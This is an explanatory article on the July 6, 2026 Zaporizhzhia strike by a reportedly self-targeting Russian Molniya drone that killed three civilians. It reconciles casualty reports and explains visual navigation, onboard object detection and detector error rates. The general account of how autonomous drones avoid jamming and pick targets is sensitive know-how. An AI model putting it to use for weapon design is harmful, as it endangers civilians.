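# The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, and the New York Times investigation of it

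## What did the New York Times report, and how are attack drones usually guided?

On July 6, 2026, a Russian attack drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from attacks on the city concluded that no one was piloting it. People had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and left software on a small onboard computer to choose what to hit there. The software was most likely steering toward propane tanks when the drone hit a wall and exploded.

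The New York Times published its investigation on August 24, 2026, in two articles by reporter Andrew E. Kramer with photographer Nicole Tung. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) covers the deaths, and a companion article covers the Nvidia computers that investigators found in drones of this kind. An adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had already written on social media that Russia was testing drones that select their own targets. On July 7, the day after the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry, said in an interview for NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia had begun putting AI into its ordinary Molniya drones. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that a pilot normally steers over a radio link. Kramer added that an AI-equipped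 Molniya had killed people, and identified its computer as a Jetson Orin, one of a line of small computers that Nvidia sells for robotics and machine vision.

The Times relied mostly on Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an obvious stake in the story. But its journalists also photographed the computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

People set the drone's destination, software made the final choice of target, and no human confirmed it. Other outlets ran headlines like Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), but "fully autonomous" can wrongly suggest that the drone roamed the country looking for something to attack. It differed only narrowly from the drones that both armies already fly in great numbers, and the difference is clear only when compared with how people normally guide those drones.

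### Four ways to guide an attack drone

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is a quadcopter with a camera, an explosive charge and a radio. Its pilot watches the camera's video through goggles and steers by hand, usually until impact. The pilot picks the target and can switch to another or call off the attack as long as the radio link holds.

The link often fails. Ukrainian operators told Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, that missions with small, cheap drones of this type usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, explains why. Jammers flood the control frequencies with noise. Portable ones protect a circle of 200 to 300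 meters around a valuable object, and larger ones cover whole areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, especially when the drone descends at the end of its attack. Even a good signal can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck hard to hit.

Some drones are controlled through a fiber-optic cable instead of by radio. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* describes a thin, light cable that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies and links it to its operator. As with radio control, a person watching the camera picture chooses the target and can change it until impact, but there is no radio signal to jam. Russia began using such drones in 2023, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, puts their range at more than 30 kilometers and credits them with helping to make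 Ukraine's foothold in Russia's Kursk region untenable by March 2025. The spool makes the drone heavier and slower, and a Ukrainian soldier interviewed for CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* complained that vehicles get stuck when discarded cable wraps around their wheels. 404 Media also found that by 2026 the cable was much more expensive than it had been three years earlier.

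Other drones have no pilot. Before launch, someone picks a target on a map and loads its coordinates, and the drone flies to that point and strikes whatever is there. Nobody looks at the target again, though on a long flight the decision to strike it may be hours old by the time the drone arrives. These drones need no control link, but they usually rely on satellite navigation to know where they are, and an enemy can jam that too. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov predicted that jamming would eventually make satellite navigation impossible across all of Russia, as he said it already was in Ukraine. He expected Russia's Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed long-range drones, to start using neural networks to identify their targets.

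With last-mile guidance, a pilot flies the drone by radio until the target is in view, confirms the target, and then hands the final approach to software. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of one such system, a module named Underdog from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The test pilot moved a square cursor over a black SUV driving along a field, selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the moving car by itself until he took back control at the last moment. Early versions of the software could cover the last 400 meters of an attack, which had increased to 2,000 meters by the summer of 2025.

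In that test the pilot was able to call off every attack. In combat near the occupied village of Borysivka, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa aimed another semiautonomous drone, a Bumblebee, at a building where he and his navigator believed a Russian drone team was hiding. He flipped a switch to release it. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building, as it was designed to do. With last-mile guidance, a person still picks the target shortly before impact but may be unable to call off the attack.

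The ordinary Molniya works in much the same way. In a second study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026), Bondar explains that once the operator has locked on to a target, the software follows a high-contrast moving object in the camera picture and corrects the flight path toward it. The attack continues even if the link to the operator fails. The software does not classify what it is following, so it could not tell a tank from a van. All the mass-produced versions of the Molniya have this feature, so AI on board a Molniya was not new by July 2026. The airframe is made of foam and plywood and at first cost about $300. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engine Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone.

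### Why both armies want fewer pilots

Jamming is the older of the two main reasons. If software can finish an attack after the signal drops, many more attacks succeed. According to Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Her figures draw on interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, Kateryna Stepanenko (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and still considered the technology "raw" in May 2025. His drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognize a target 500 meters away.

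Last-mile guidance also leaves most of the flight exposed to jamming, because a pilot has to bring the drone within sight of the target before it can lock on. The head of another Ukrainian manufacturer, whom Stepanenko also cites, said in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of next to likely targets, which made it hard to keep a connection from the moment of launch. Better software for the last two kilometers can't help a drone that loses its connection before then. A drone that needs no link at any stage avoids this problem.

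The other reason is the danger to pilots. Radio links and cables have a limited range, which keeps drone crews fairly close to the enemy, and both armies now target them. Russia has an elite drone organization for this purpose, Rubikon (also spelled Rubicon). Its detachments typically attack drone teams and supply lines well behind the front, according to *Inside Rubicon* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States. In Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025), a Ukrainian operator explained that a drone is easy to replace, but "it's hard to replace a drone pilot." Ukraine also made Russian drone crews priority targets when Robert Brovdi took command of its Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate drone branch of its military, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia's drone nests*.

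Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation and later its defense minister, explicitly linked AI to operators' safety. He said in remarks that appear in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone face Rubikon, Russia’s deadly new unit targeting drone operators* that growing autonomy would let Ukraine gradually take its operators off the front line. Autonomy also appeals to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy because it shortens training. Bondar found in her 2025 study for CSIS that a soldier can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas manual flying takes long practice.

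### AI drones in 2025

This did not mean that drones were choosing their own targets in large numbers. In March 2025 Bondar wrote for CSIS that the battlefield did not yet have real autonomy, because the technology was not good enough, and that Ukrainian forces had humans decide whether to strike. She also told the journalist Scott Nover that "killer robots" were not in use in Ukraine, at least not yet, according to his article *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

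Three months later, Stepanenko similarly concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that both had put their effort into fiber-optic drones, which were simpler and worked. She describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, locks on to an armored vehicle and then swerves at the last minute into a pile of debris. She also describes an exception, a new Russian drone that a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed flying in a group of six in May 2025. It navigated by comparing the terrain below with stored images, reportedly selected targets by itself, and needed no operator to approve the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day as a test.

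That description fits the V2U, a drone that Bondar examined in her 2026 study for CSIS. The ones Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 carried a modem for mobile phone networks, so an operator may have helped fly them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. Bondar judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, about a year after she had found none on either side.

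The New York Times was more cautious at the end of 2025, reporting that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. The two judgments are compatible because a drone can select its own target and still depend on people to plan its route and launch it, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did. The newspaper also reported that drones under full human control remained far more common than semiautonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds.

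The technology has continued to develop since. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance may mean only navigation without satellites, so the Kyiv strike was not necessarily like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

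### What a self-targeting drone adds

With all four ordinary kinds of guidance, a person picks the specific object or place to strike, either a pilot watching a screen or a planner marking a map. In a self-targeting drone, software makes that choice. People still choose a general area and a kind of object, such as propane tanks at a certain gas station. The software then searches the camera image for a match and steers the drone toward it.

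The software in an ordinary Molniya only has to keep following a patch of the picture that a pilot has marked. A self-targeting drone needs an object detector, which is software trained on many images to find and label given kinds of object. Kramer mentions rivers, military trucks and people as categories that such systems can be trained to recognize. Once the drone is on its way, no one sees which tank or truck the software has selected, or who is standing next to it. Specialists would say that there is no human in the loop, meaning that no one has to confirm the target before the weapon strikes.

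An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as Bondar restates it in her 2025 study for CSIS. Governments and lawyers also use other definitions. A drone with last-mile guidance doesn't meet this one, because a pilot has already selected the target when the software takes over. Neither does a drone that flies to fixed coordinates, because its software doesn't select a target. The Zaporizhzhia drone does meet the definition if the Ukrainian experts have interpreted its software correctly, even though people had picked the gas station.

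## What happened in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026?

Russian drones attacked several gas stations in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. One of these attacks killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Local officials reported it that day as another drone strike. The attack's connection with AI became public only seven weeks later, when the New York Times published Kramer's investigation.

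The main news in Ukraine on the day of the strike was Russia's overnight attack on Kyiv and the surrounding region with 68 missiles and 351 drones. The attack killed nineteen people in the capital and nine in the region, according to Ukrainian Photographers' *Tragedy in Vyshneve and ballistic strikes on the capital* (2026), a chronicle of the week's attacks.

### From the first alert to the final count

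The earliest information came from Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional military administration and in effect the governor. *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал at 9:57 a.m., relays his messages. Fedorov first warned residents about drones, and 20 minutes later he reported explosions. He then wrote that Russia had been attacking gas stations in the city since the morning and that, according to preliminary information, one strike had injured three people. The article's opening line misdates the explosions to July 5, but its headline data and publication time point to July 6.

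No deaths were known at that point. At 4:33 p.m., *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) relayed an announcement from Ukraine's State Emergency Service that a drone had hit a gas station, killing one woman and injuring ten other people, including a child. The explosion had damaged the station and several cars. Emergency crews were still working there, and officials were still checking the number of injured.

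That evening Fedorov announced a second death. At 9:22 p.m., РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported his statement that an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man had died and nine people were injured. Three minutes later, Шподарева's *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported the same totals from the emergency service, which said the injured were five women, three men and an eight-year-old boy, and that five of the nine were in hospital.

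The final total for the day was three dead and 28 injured, according to *Інформаційні матеріали щодо ведення бойових дій військовими частинами та підрозділами Військово-Морських Сил* (Білоус, Соколовський and colleagues, 2026), a weekly digest of public reports compiled at a Ukrainian naval institute. The total covers every Russian attack on the city and the surrounding district that day, so most of the 28 were injured away from this gas station.

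Ukrainian Photographers also lists three dead and 28 injured, among them an 18-year-old woman and an eight-year-old boy, but dates the attack July 7. This looks like a dating error rather than a second attack with identical casualties. The chronicle's figures for July 5 and July 8 also match Білоус and colleagues' figures for July 4 and July 7, so its compilers probably used the dates on which officials published their daily totals.

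### Do the figures agree?

Between the afternoon and the evening, the number of dead rose from one to two while the number of injured fell from ten to nine. These counts are consistent if one of the ten injured people died, which would leave the total at 11. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, supports this explanation. It reports that Bubynets died in hospital and that Svirin and Karpiy also died later of their wounds.

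Karpiy was still alive when Fedorov made his evening statement, or officials did not yet know he had died. If he was one of the three injured men on the emergency service's list, the strike killed three people and injured eight others, though no official appears to have published that count.

The day's death toll of three for the city and district is also consistent with this. Two were the people whose deaths Fedorov had already announced, and the third was presumably Karpiy. If so, no other attack on the city or district killed anyone that day, even though there were many. Білоус and colleagues record 1,163 strikes on 45 towns and villages across the region, more than on any other day in the first week of July. Drones, mostly small piloted ones, carried out 782 of the strikes.

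The victims' ages help show that the local reports and the later investigation describe the same strike. Svirin's age matches that of the man in Fedorov's statement. On July 7, Лютіков (2026) named Bubynets in *У неї було багато планів* as a student who had died in the previous day's drone strike on a gas station, and said she had been working while studying. Fedorov and the emergency service gave the young woman's age as 18 and Kramer gives it as 19, but only one young woman was killed, so both ages must refer to Bubynets. Officials had incomplete information that day and also changed the injured boy's age, which they gave as 11 in the afternoon and as eight that evening.

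### Which station, and at what hour?

Fedorov described the location of the fatal strike only as the grounds of a gas station in the city. The local reports do not include the station's name, brand or address.

The time of the strike is also uncertain. In its evening statement, the emergency service attributed the deaths to a drone attack that morning. *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, a report by the Ukrainian television channel Pryamyi, put the strike in the afternoon. It cited Fedorov, but his statement gives no hour in the versions other outlets published. "Afternoon" may be a loose translation, since the Ukrainian word *vden* can mean "in the afternoon" or "during the day."

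The emergency service had crews at the station, so its statement deserves more weight. A morning strike also fits with the first death becoming known only in the afternoon, because Bubynets did not die on the spot. But at 4:33 p.m. crews were still clearing the site and nobody was sure how many people had been hurt, which would be rather slow for a single gas station hit before ten in the morning. KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026), a news report published at 5:23 p.m., also has a headline meaning that Russia had attacked a gas station in the city "again," so there may have been a separate strike later in the day. The morning is the better guess, but it is certain only that the drone hit before 4:33 p.m.

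This also leaves it unclear where the three people in Fedorov's first report were injured. They may have been at the station where Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy were fatally wounded, in which case officials at first knew of only three of the 11 victims. But Fedorov was describing several attacks and linked the three to just one of them, so they could equally have been at another station.

### The drone's last moments

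Kramer writes that a small drone that looked like a model airplane swooped down toward the gas station. Bubynets ran but could not get away in time. The drone crashed into a wall and exploded, throwing shrapnel across the area.

Fedorov had described a hit on the station's grounds. The two descriptions are compatible if the wall stood on the grounds or right beside them. The damage to the station and the cars shows that the explosion was close, but the published accounts do not give the wall's exact position or its distance from the people who were hit.

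Because of the collision, the drone never reached its target, so the point of impact cannot show what the software had selected. The view that it was heading for propane tanks rests on what Ukrainian officials found on its computer. If they are right, the software was steering toward an object at a working gas station and did not single out any of the three people killed, who were within range of the shrapnel.

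It is also unknown what kind of drones hit the other gas stations that day. Russia could have sent both piloted and self-targeting drones against gas stations within a few hours.

### Tests in a city already under attack

The drone that killed the three civilians was one of several. Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia was testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia against military recruitment centers and the pumps and propane tanks at gas stations. Investigators had found some of these drones before July 6. Some had exploded on impact and others had come down intact. Investigators continued their work after the deaths, and on July 24 Nicole Tung photographed one of them, a Ukrainian, in the city with a recovered Molniya drone.

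According to Kramer, it is unclear why Russia chose these targets for its tests. One possible reason is that its forces were already attacking gas stations all over Ukraine. Ukrnafta (2026), an oil company that runs gas stations, counted more than 30 stations destroyed by Russian attacks in the first seven months of the year. Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026) gives the account of Frida Stoltz, a Swedish aid volunteer who was waiting for a pump in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometers from the fighting, when an explosion hit the station.

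Russia attacked stations with very different weapons in the days around July 6. 24 Канал reported that a drone set fire to a station in the northeastern city of Sumy on the evening of July 4, injuring three women. The next day, an attack on a station in Izium, in the Kharkiv region, apparently with a Tornado-S truck-mounted rocket launcher, killed a 19-year-old employee and injured four of his colleagues. A drone hit a station in Kharkiv on July 6. Two days later, a ballistic missile attack in the Odesa region that struck the grounds of a gas station killed four people, according to Ukrainian Photographers.

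An attack on a gas station therefore doesn't by itself show that a drone chose its own target. Rockets and ballistic missiles can hit a gas station without being able to detect propane tanks, and a pilot can fly an ordinary Molniya into a fuel pump. Any evidence that the July 6 drone differed from these weapons has to come from its wreckage.

On June 23 a drone damaged a gas station building in Zaporizhzhia and injured a 23-year-old woman, according to the news agency UNN's *Russians attacked a gas station and a parking lot in Zaporizhzhia*. Three days later a gas station in the city caught fire during an evening attack with drones and guided bombs, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia with drones and KAB bombs*. Either strike could have been one of the tests the air defense officials meant, but neither report identifies the kind of guidance used.

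Strikes also hit civilian targets other than gas stations in the city. According to РБК-Україна, jet-powered drones damaged a meat-processing plant on July 2, guided bombs hit a factory on July 3, killing one person, and a drone killed an employee at a post office that evening. On July 4 another series of strikes damaged an apartment building. The strike that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy came in the middle of a week of almost daily attacks, and nothing in the first reports set it apart.

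### The gas station attack of July 9

Three days later Russia attacked a gas station in the city again. УНН's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that a drone started a fire, killed one person and injured three others. Костенко (2026), in *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, gave the same figures that evening. Ukrainian Photographers later listed one dead and four injured, but its count covered both the gas station and a logistics center, which may explain the extra injury. The station and the cars near it burned out completely.

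The July 9 attack had the same kind of target as the tests that local officials described, in the same city and week. An autonomous drone is therefore conceivable, but no known source ties one to this attack. A piloted drone could have done the same damage, and without published findings from the wreckage there is no basis for counting this death with the three of July 6.

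## How could the drone find its way and pick a target without a pilot?

The drone that hit the wall in Zaporizhzhia carried a camera and a computer but had no antenna through which a pilot could have steered it. If Ukrainian officials are right, software kept it on course and then picked the object to hit. Civilian machines use the same techniques. Published accounts describe this drone only briefly, so much of what outsiders can say about how it worked is based on similar Russian drones and on computer vision in general.

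### The Molniya with and without a pilot

Workers can assemble the Molniya (Russian for "lightning") by hand in a small warehouse, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Cheap but dangerous* (2026). Its electronics, engines and optics come largely from the civilian market, primarily in China. Oleksii Babenko, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds a similar drone, recalled that some parts of the early Russian versions were held together with hot glue that began to melt at about 30°C.

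Ukrainian soldiers call drones like the Molniya "wings." A Molniya has to keep moving forward to stay in the air, so it can't hover in front of a target while its pilot lines up the attack, as a quadcopter can. But it can carry a heavier warhead and fly farther. One Ukrainian analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that the most common version usually carries three to five kilograms over about 30 kilometers. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) puts the range at up to 40 kilometers, and Beskrestnov told NV that it was 50 to 60. The estimates differ partly because crews can carry less explosive to fly farther. Zaporizhzhia is only about 14 kilometers from the front, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), so the city is within range by any of these estimates.

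The autonomous version has no radio link and no pilot. Euromaidan Press says it carries only a camera and an onboard computer, which navigate, search for a target and carry out the final attack. Before July 6, Ukraine had found wreckage with a camera and computer but no antenna, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation. Beskrestnov told NV that the AI Molniyas have no satellite navigation either, but he was speaking of the type in general. The published findings on the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy mention only the lack of antennas.

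It is unclear how common the autonomous version was by then. Ukraine says Russia had been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May. On July 3, three days before the deaths, Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. The same day, *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun to deploy the new version in the region on a mass scale. "Mass" may be too strong, since local air defense officials still described the flights as tests weeks later.

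Even the number of ordinary Molniyas is unclear. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 a month, more than ten times the number of Molniya-2 launches reported for September 2025. Either Russia greatly expanded production or the two figures count different things.

### What the Jetson Orin does on board

A Jetson Orin is a complete computer, though the smallest models take up less space than a bank card. Like the Nvidia chips in data centers, it contains a graphics processor, which performs many simple calculations at once. Image recognition consists mostly of such calculations.

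Training recognition software takes far more computing power than running it. Powerful computers process thousands of pictures, often for many hours or days, to produce a trained model, which is essentially a large file of numbers. A Jetson can then apply the model to new pictures many times a second on battery power.

The drone could do without a radio link because the trained model processes the camera picture on the drone's own computer. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that one drone Beskrestnov examined neither sent nor received signals, so jamming had no effect on it. Equipment that detects drones by their radio transmissions can't pick up such a drone either. But the people who launched it can't correct an error or call off the attack.

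Ukrainian officials found the terrain images for navigation on the Jetson module, so it apparently helped the drone find its way. DroneXL is therefore only partly right to contrast the Jetson with a navigation chip and call it "the thing that decides." The module also comes from the factory with no targets in it, and what it does in a drone depends on the software and destination that people load. In a warehouse robot, it could run a model that recognizes boxes.

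### Getting to the gas station

Kramer does not say in what form people gave the drone its destination. For most drones, the destination is a set of coordinates, sometimes with waypoints along the route.

Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its speed, its heading and the time since launch, but small errors add up. If the heading is off by two degrees, the drone will be almost half a kilometer off course after 14 kilometers, easily enough to miss a gas station.

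Visual navigation corrects this error. The computer stores pictures of the terrain in which each point has known coordinates. Software compares the current camera picture with the stored picture of the area where the drone should be, and looks for the position where roads, riverbanks and the outlines of buildings line up best. The difference between that position and the expected one is how far the drone has drifted, and the autopilot adjusts the course to correct it. The software repeats the comparison during the flight to keep errors from building up.

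Visual navigation is much older than the current wave of AI. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched camera pictures with stored images to find their way to targets that people had picked. Navigating this way therefore doesn't make a weapon able to choose what to strike.

Ukrainian officials told Kramer that they could view the terrain images on the computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack because its owners had not encrypted it. The images would have let the drone follow landmarks and stay on course. How its software matched the images to the terrain is not public. The closest known parallel is the V2U. Kohanets, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, reports in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* that it also navigates by stored terrain photographs. Beskrestnov told NV that the AI in the new Molniyas looked very similar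 to the V2U's, so it is reasonable to suppose they navigate the same way.

The July 6 drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza. The drones may not have coordinated with one another, since drones launched together toward the same destination would arrive at about the same time anyway. In a 2026 study for CSIS, Bondar suggests that V2Us, which have flown in groups of six or seven, may use their cameras to recognize each other and keep formation, but she calls this an inference. Nobody has reported that the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia did this.

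Visual navigation also has limited precision. Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS found that Ukrainian forces expected their own autonomously navigating drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" instead of at an exact point. An error of a few dozen meters matters much more when the target is a tank the size of a van than when it is a large depot. Software that finds the tank in the camera image can correct that error, and it can also guide the drone to a target that isn't exactly where the planner thought. This is presumably what Kramer means when he writes that an AI-guided drone can be more accurate than a munition programmed to hit coordinates.

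### How software finds a propane tank

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that give the color and brightness of each point. An object detector turns this grid into a short list. Each entry has a rectangle around part of the picture, a label such as "truck" or "propane tank," and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1.

The software turns the grid into the list through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as the rounded end of a cylinder. The software learns what a propane tank looks like from example pictures, not from a programmer's description. During training, it labels the pictures, compares its labels with the correct ones and adjusts millions of numbers slightly so that its next attempt is a little better. Kramer points out that this helps such a system deal with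 situations nobody planned for, and also that nobody can fully predict what it will do. An investigator can learn from a detector's list of categories what it is supposed to find, but not which other objects it will mistake for those.

dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* describes the software as containing "target templates." If it was a trained detector, as Kramer's account implies, the phrase is misleading. Visual navigation does depend on stored pictures of specific places. A detector keeps no such gallery, and it can label a tank at a gas station that appears in none of its training pictures.

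Many detectors give high scores to things they have mislabeled, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the detector is right nine times out of ten. Designers choose a threshold, and the software ignores everything that scores below it. With a low threshold, it finds nearly all the tanks but also accepts many things that aren't tanks. Raising the threshold removes most of these errors but makes the software miss some real tanks. No setting avoids both kinds of mistake, and the right balance depends on how serious each would be. A designer who cares mainly about hitting something has a reason to set the threshold low.

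Once the software has settled on an object, the rest resembles ordinary last-mile guidance.

Ukrainian officials have named propane tanks as one kind of target in the Zaporizhzhia drone's training, but they have not published the full list of targets, the threshold or any measure of accuracy. It is also unknown how the software was meant to choose between several tanks at the same station.

The information about the drone's training comes from one expert, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." Training pictures are easier to produce with computer-generated scenes, because the program that draws a tank already has its exact position and nobody has to label it by hand. But real gas stations have dirt, glare, parked trucks and odd shadows that a simulation may leave out,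 so a detector that does well in virtual scenes can do much worse over a real street.

Experience in the war supports this concern. Stepanenko reports that in February 2024 Western experts doubted whether Russia's Lancet could reliably recognize objects. Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS found that recognition models need constant new battlefield data to stay accurate. Flights over Zaporizhzhia could have provided such data. Beskrestnov wrote on July 3 that Russia was using the V2U platform to train its neural network, the type of software that modern object detectors use.

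### What happens to people in the picture

A detector can only assign labels from the list it was trained on. If "person" isn't on that list, someone standing beside a propane tank will appear in the camera image but not in the detector's output. The rest of the program receives only the tank's label and position, so it can't take the person into account when selecting a target.

Adding "person" to the list would not protect anyone unless a programmer also wrote an instruction for what the drone should do when a person appears near the target, such as turn away or crash in an empty field. The same label could also be used to target people. Nothing published about the Zaporizhzhia drone shows whether its software could label people or, if it could, what it was meant to do when it detected them.

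A similar drone, the V2U, may react to more than fixed objects. Bondar's 2026 study for CSIS lists vehicles, infrastructure and human activity among the things it can recognize. In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar also writes that the V2U recognizes things by contrast, shape and motion instead of classifying them, which is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that the drone runs an object detector. According to Gwara Media, Russian forces used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, so Russia had apparently tried AI drones on this kind of target before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. But we can't assume that the Molniya recognizes the same categories as the V2U without evidence from its own software.

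The software can also mislabel objects that aren't on its list. A detector trained on propane tanks may have had no training images of a water boiler, a rolled-up carpet or a white delivery van seen from behind. If one of these looks enough like a tank to score above the threshold, the software will report a tank.

### How often would a detector be wrong?

Even a good detector can produce more false finds than true ones. Suppose a hypothetical detector finds 95 percent of the propane tanks in view and mislabels 1 percent of other objects as tanks. It searches a neighborhood with 500 objects, including three tanks.

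On average, the detector will find 95 percent of the three tanks, or about 2.9, and mislabel 1 percent of the other 497 objects as tanks, or about five. That makes roughly eight objects labeled "tank," of which five are something else. A drone that picked one of the eight at random would choose wrongly almost two times out of three, even though the detector is right about 99 percent of the objects it examines.

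The reason is that tanks are rare. There are so many other objects that a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among the few tanks. The result changes a great deal with the threshold and with the number of other objects around:

| Invented scene | True finds | False finds | Share of "tank" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 objects, 3 of them tanks | 2.9 | 5.0 | 36% |
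| Same scene, higher threshold (finds 80% of tanks, mislabels 0.1% of the rest) | 2.4 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 50 objects, 3 of them tanks, original threshold | 2.9 | 0.5 | 86% |

The last row shows how much the drone's accuracy depends on the destination that people load. If the drone starts its search close to a gas station, the camera takes in fewer unrelated objects, so a "tank" label is much more likely to be correct. If a navigation error takes the same drone to a residential street with 500 objects and no tanks, it will still wrongly label about five objects as tanks.

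A real drone differs from this example in ways that can help or hurt. It has only one warhead, so it must choose one object to steer toward, and choosing the one with the highest score may work better than choosing at random. It also takes many pictures on its approach, which helps with brief errors, such as those caused by a reflection that lasts a fraction of a second. This helps much less with an object that looks like a tank, because the detector is likely to repeat the mistake in every picture. Without test results from the software, no one can say whether the Zaporizhzhia drone would have done better or worse than the invented one.

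### Why did it hit a wall?

DroneXL reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building and exploded near a group of people sheltering there. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, also says it failed to maneuver around a building near the gas station. Kramer says only that the drone crashed as it tried to navigate toward the station. "Failed to get around" could suggest that the software had detected the building and tried to avoid it, but no published finding shows that it could do so.

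Recognizing a target and avoiding obstacles are separate tasks. A detector can mark a tank in the picture, but it won't mark other things in the drone's path, such as a wall, unless they are among its categories. To avoid a collision, a drone needs an estimate of the distance to everything ahead and enough time and space to turn. Software can estimate distance from a single moving camera, since nearby things shift across the picture faster than distant ones, but a designer has to add this function. Many civilian quadcopters stop in the air when their sensors register an obstacle, which a Molniya can't do.

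The drone could have hit the building for several reasons, so the collision is weak evidence of how well the software could recognize propane tanks. It does not necessarily mean that the drone had recognized the tanks and overlooked the building in front of them. If the camera had a clear view of a tank, there was no wall on the straight line between the two, and a drone flying along that line should have reached the tank unless wind or a clipped wing threw it off course. The drone may instead have swung too wide while turning toward the tank. It may not have found a tank yet and still have been flying low toward the station, guided by terrain images that show roofs from above but not necessarily how tall the buildings are. Or the detector may have mistaken something on or near the building for a tank, and the software steered the drone toward it.

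According to DroneXL, Col. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so that they could fix them. That would have been difficult for this flight, because the drone had no transmitter to send back video. Unless another drone was filming, its operators would have had to work out what went wrong from pictures of the damage or from the news.

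## What is the evidence that no human was steering the drone?

The evidence that no pilot controlled the drone is fairly strong, because several different finds support it. There is weaker evidence that software chose what to hit, since a drone without a pilot could still be flying to a point that someone marked on a map. Ruling that out requires knowing what was on the drone's computer, and the only accounts of that come from Ukrainian officials and experts.

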